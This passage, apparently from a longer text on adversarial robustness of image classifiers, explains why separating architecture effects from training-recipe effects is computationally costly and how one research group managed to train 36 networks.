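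Separating the effect of structure from that of training takes much more computation, because researchers have to train several structures with the same recipe and at least one structure with several recipes. Training one network on ImageNet for 100 epochs takes about 128 million forward and backward passes, the same number as 256 attacks of the size used on TA-Bench. A seven-step adversarial training run takes about eight times that. Awad and colleagues could train 36 networks partly because Google donated the computing time and because they used a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. Most other groups download victims that are already trained, so the networks they compare differ in training recipe as well as architecture.
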